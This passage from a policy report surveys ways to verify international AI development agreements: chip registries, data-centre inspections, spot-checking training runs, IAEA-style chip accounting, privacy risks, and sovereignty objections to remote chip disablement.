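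They describe six largely independent ways to verify the four claims. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, either to intercept data passing between chips or to measure physical signals such as power. Inspectors could fit some of these devices to existing chips. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, because a large AI project has many employees and interviews require no new technology. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective these methods would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews.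 They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, which is encouraging, although a plausible design can still fail when a well-funded state attacks it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, is more confident about people, and says whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective". It also gives a time estimate for each mechanism, covering both design and implementation:

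| Mechanism | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | High feasibility, under 1 year |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | Technically feasible now |
| Location checks by signal timing | Near-term, if software is enough | High feasibility, 2 to 4 years |
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Requires R&D | Medium feasibility, 2 to 5 years |

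Scher and Thiergart estimate these times by assuming that governments everywhere respond as urgently as the US did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. A "medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary technical advance within a year, so we can infer little from it about progress on an ordinary research budget.

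Their main practical conclusion is that access to data centres can often replace technology. If states let inspectors in, the inspectors could count chips and install cameras without waiting for secure hardware. According to Ansari, an earlier review by Wasil and colleagues also found that inspections need some further research but no fundamental breakthrough. Ansari, Wasil and Scher all consider inspections technically feasible, but states would still have to agree to admit inspectors.

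Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because they doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Millions of older chips are already in use, and inspectors would have to find those through declarations, purchase records and intelligence.

### Repeating part of a training run

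Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for, so many treaty proposals build on a method for verifying training runs that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. As Ansari describes it, software built into the chips would periodically save a snapshot of a model's parameters and calculate a "hash", a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. Inspectors would later choose some of the chips, read their logs and ask the developer for a training record that explains those logs.

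To check the record, inspectors could start from one snapshot, repeat the next segment of training on the declared data and see whether they reached the next snapshot. They would need to repeat only a sample of the segments. If a record had 10,000 segments and 1% of them were false, repeating 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, because $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$.

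For a training run of $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, even this 3% sample would require $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about five weeks at 40% utilisation. The inspectors would also need a cluster that both sides trusted, since the developer would have to load its model and training data onto it. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster because the main alternative, a mathematical proof that reveals nothing else about the model, takes too much computation at this scale.

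A determined developer might also invent a false record that produces the right snapshots. Nobody has yet shown how to rule this out efficiently, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future research. Baker and colleagues list tests for such records among the main unsolved problems.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Many treaty proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of the material countries declare and sends inspectors to check the accounts against what is there. It also uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

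Chip accounts could work the same way. If a data centre had 40,000 chips at the last inspection, received 12,000 and sent away 2,000, inspectors should find 50,000. A shortage would mean that some chips had gone missing, though it wouldn't show where they went.

Inspectors could keep a second account of what the chips did. The 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year. If verified jobs used 410 million of them, 28 million, or about 6%, are unaccounted for. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that is enough for a training run of $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about the size of the one behind Llama 3.1 405B. At a large site, the accounts therefore have to be accurate to within a few per cent, or inspectors could miss an entire frontier-scale run.

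Nuclear inspectors also consider "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon. The cluster threshold in the revoked US order worked similarly, because a cluster at the threshold needed about 29 days to complete a reportable run. A treaty could use the same calculation to schedule inspections, so that inspectors would return before a site could finish training a prohibited model.

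Ansari also draws a lesson from the IAEA that chips don't have to be tamper-proof. Governance hardware would be useful if it made evasion too expensive for companies and left evidence when a state interfered with it. A state laboratory might be able to alter or take apart a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive. If each alteration left a mark, inspectors could check a random sample of chips for tampering, just as they could sample registered chips to see whether any were missing.

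Inspecting a sample of chips wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the manufacturer built into every chip, because the chips would all look alike and none would show signs of later tampering. Inspectors would have to compare the finished chips with a trusted design, which Baker and colleagues list as another research problem.

The comparison with nuclear material has other limits. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they can uranium. A trained model is also a file, and someone who steals a copy doesn't need the cluster that trained it. A state that has a nuclear weapon design still has to obtain the material.

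Chips have one advantage over nuclear equipment, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, while each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the nuclear system took decades to build, developed largely in response to crises and still failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. It is good evidence that states can accept inspections of a dangerous technology, but weaker evidence that they could agree on them quickly enough to keep up with AI.

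### Privacy and concentrated power

The mechanisms also differ in how much power they give to whoever runs them. A registry reveals who owns chips, a provider's report can reveal a company's plans, and a remote off-switch lets whoever controls it shut down a company's computers. Sastry and colleagues support using compute to govern AI, but warn that governments could also use it to infringe civil liberties, protect large companies from competitors or entrench authoritarian rule.

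To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and ordinary chips. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. At cloud prices in early 2024, renting enough compute for $10^{26}$ operations cost at least about $100 million, so a duty that starts at that threshold would affect large companies rather than individuals. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper, so they want governments to review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.

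They would reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. They also recommend safeguards such as judicial review, public reports and limits on what information officials may request. These safeguards would help in a country with independent courts, but they wouldn't protect people from a government that controls its courts, even if it used the same registry.

Confidential computing could reduce the conflict with privacy. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run private safety tests. They expect that attackers could break current versions, so it would be risky for a state to trust these versions with its most valuable models.

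### Is hardware metering worth building?

Ansari would make on-chip metering a research priority because every threshold depends on a count of computation, and no regulator can obtain that count independently. Scher and Thiergart also want work on secure hardware to start early, but they expect faster results from a different design. They think engineers could develop and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years, then attach it to existing chips.

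Much of the difference between the two timetables comes from this choice. Meters built into new chips spread only as fast as companies replace old ones, which accounts for Ansari's four years of deployment. Adding a device to existing chips avoids that wait, but inspectors first have to find the chips and gain access to them. Manufacturers would also have to mass-produce the devices, and each state would have to trust that nobody had hidden a backdoor in them.

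Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler measure that doesn't count operations. Inspectors would limit how much data could enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still generate text but could not easily exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for a big training run. Ansari considers such limits near-term if they apply to external network equipment and speculative if manufacturers build them into the chips. He also cites research showing that developers can now spread large training runs across sites using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, which could make the limits much less useful.

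Either kind of device would help most once the parties to a treaty had a fairly complete register of chips and had to establish how the chips' owners used them.

### Will chip production stay concentrated?

Ansari's sources disagree about how long a few companies will dominate chip production. Belfield thinks China is years, if not decades, from an independent supply of advanced chips, but Cheung reports that some Chinese chips are already close to recent Western designs. Both could be right, because a country can design good chips before it can manufacture them in large numbers without foreign machines.

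Export controls could shorten the period of concentration. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would strengthen its incentive to build a separate supply chain. Ansari cites a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls can speed up a rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. If China built a separate supply chain, the US and its allies could no longer put meters into Chinese chips by regulating their own manufacturers, and would need China's agreement.

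Training could also become harder to find even if chip production stays concentrated. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. The largest of these models had about a fortieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, so they don't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way. The critic Milton Mueller goes further and argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require control over computing in general.

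How long the period of concentration needs to last depends on what governments want to do with it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently stop a particular capability from spreading, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification to monitor the newest models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. Even a few years of monitoring would help governments prepare, but a permanent ban on a capability would need controls that could outlast the current supply chain.

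### Would states accept foreign control over their chips?

Countries that import chips have good reason to object if a foreign government can switch those chips off. Ansari considers remote disablement well suited to an agreement between two states because it would let each side respond to violations. He also rates it as politically speculative, since most of that power would belong to the few countries where companies design and make the chips. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the guarantee processor, concede that fully automatic on-chip checks are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

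Sharing the decision among several governments wouldn't entirely remove this problem. If ten governments had to approve every large training run, any one of them could block the others' runs. If approval from six of the ten were enough, six allies could approve their own runs and reject everyone else's. Sastry and colleagues describe this kind of shared control as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases.

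The IAEA comparison supports an AI treaty that requires chips to record their use without letting anyone abroad disable them. The IAEA inspects countries that have consented and reports violations, but it can't shut down their reactors remotely. States would have to respond to violations of the AI treaty through sanctions, export controls or other political means, as they do with nuclear agreements.
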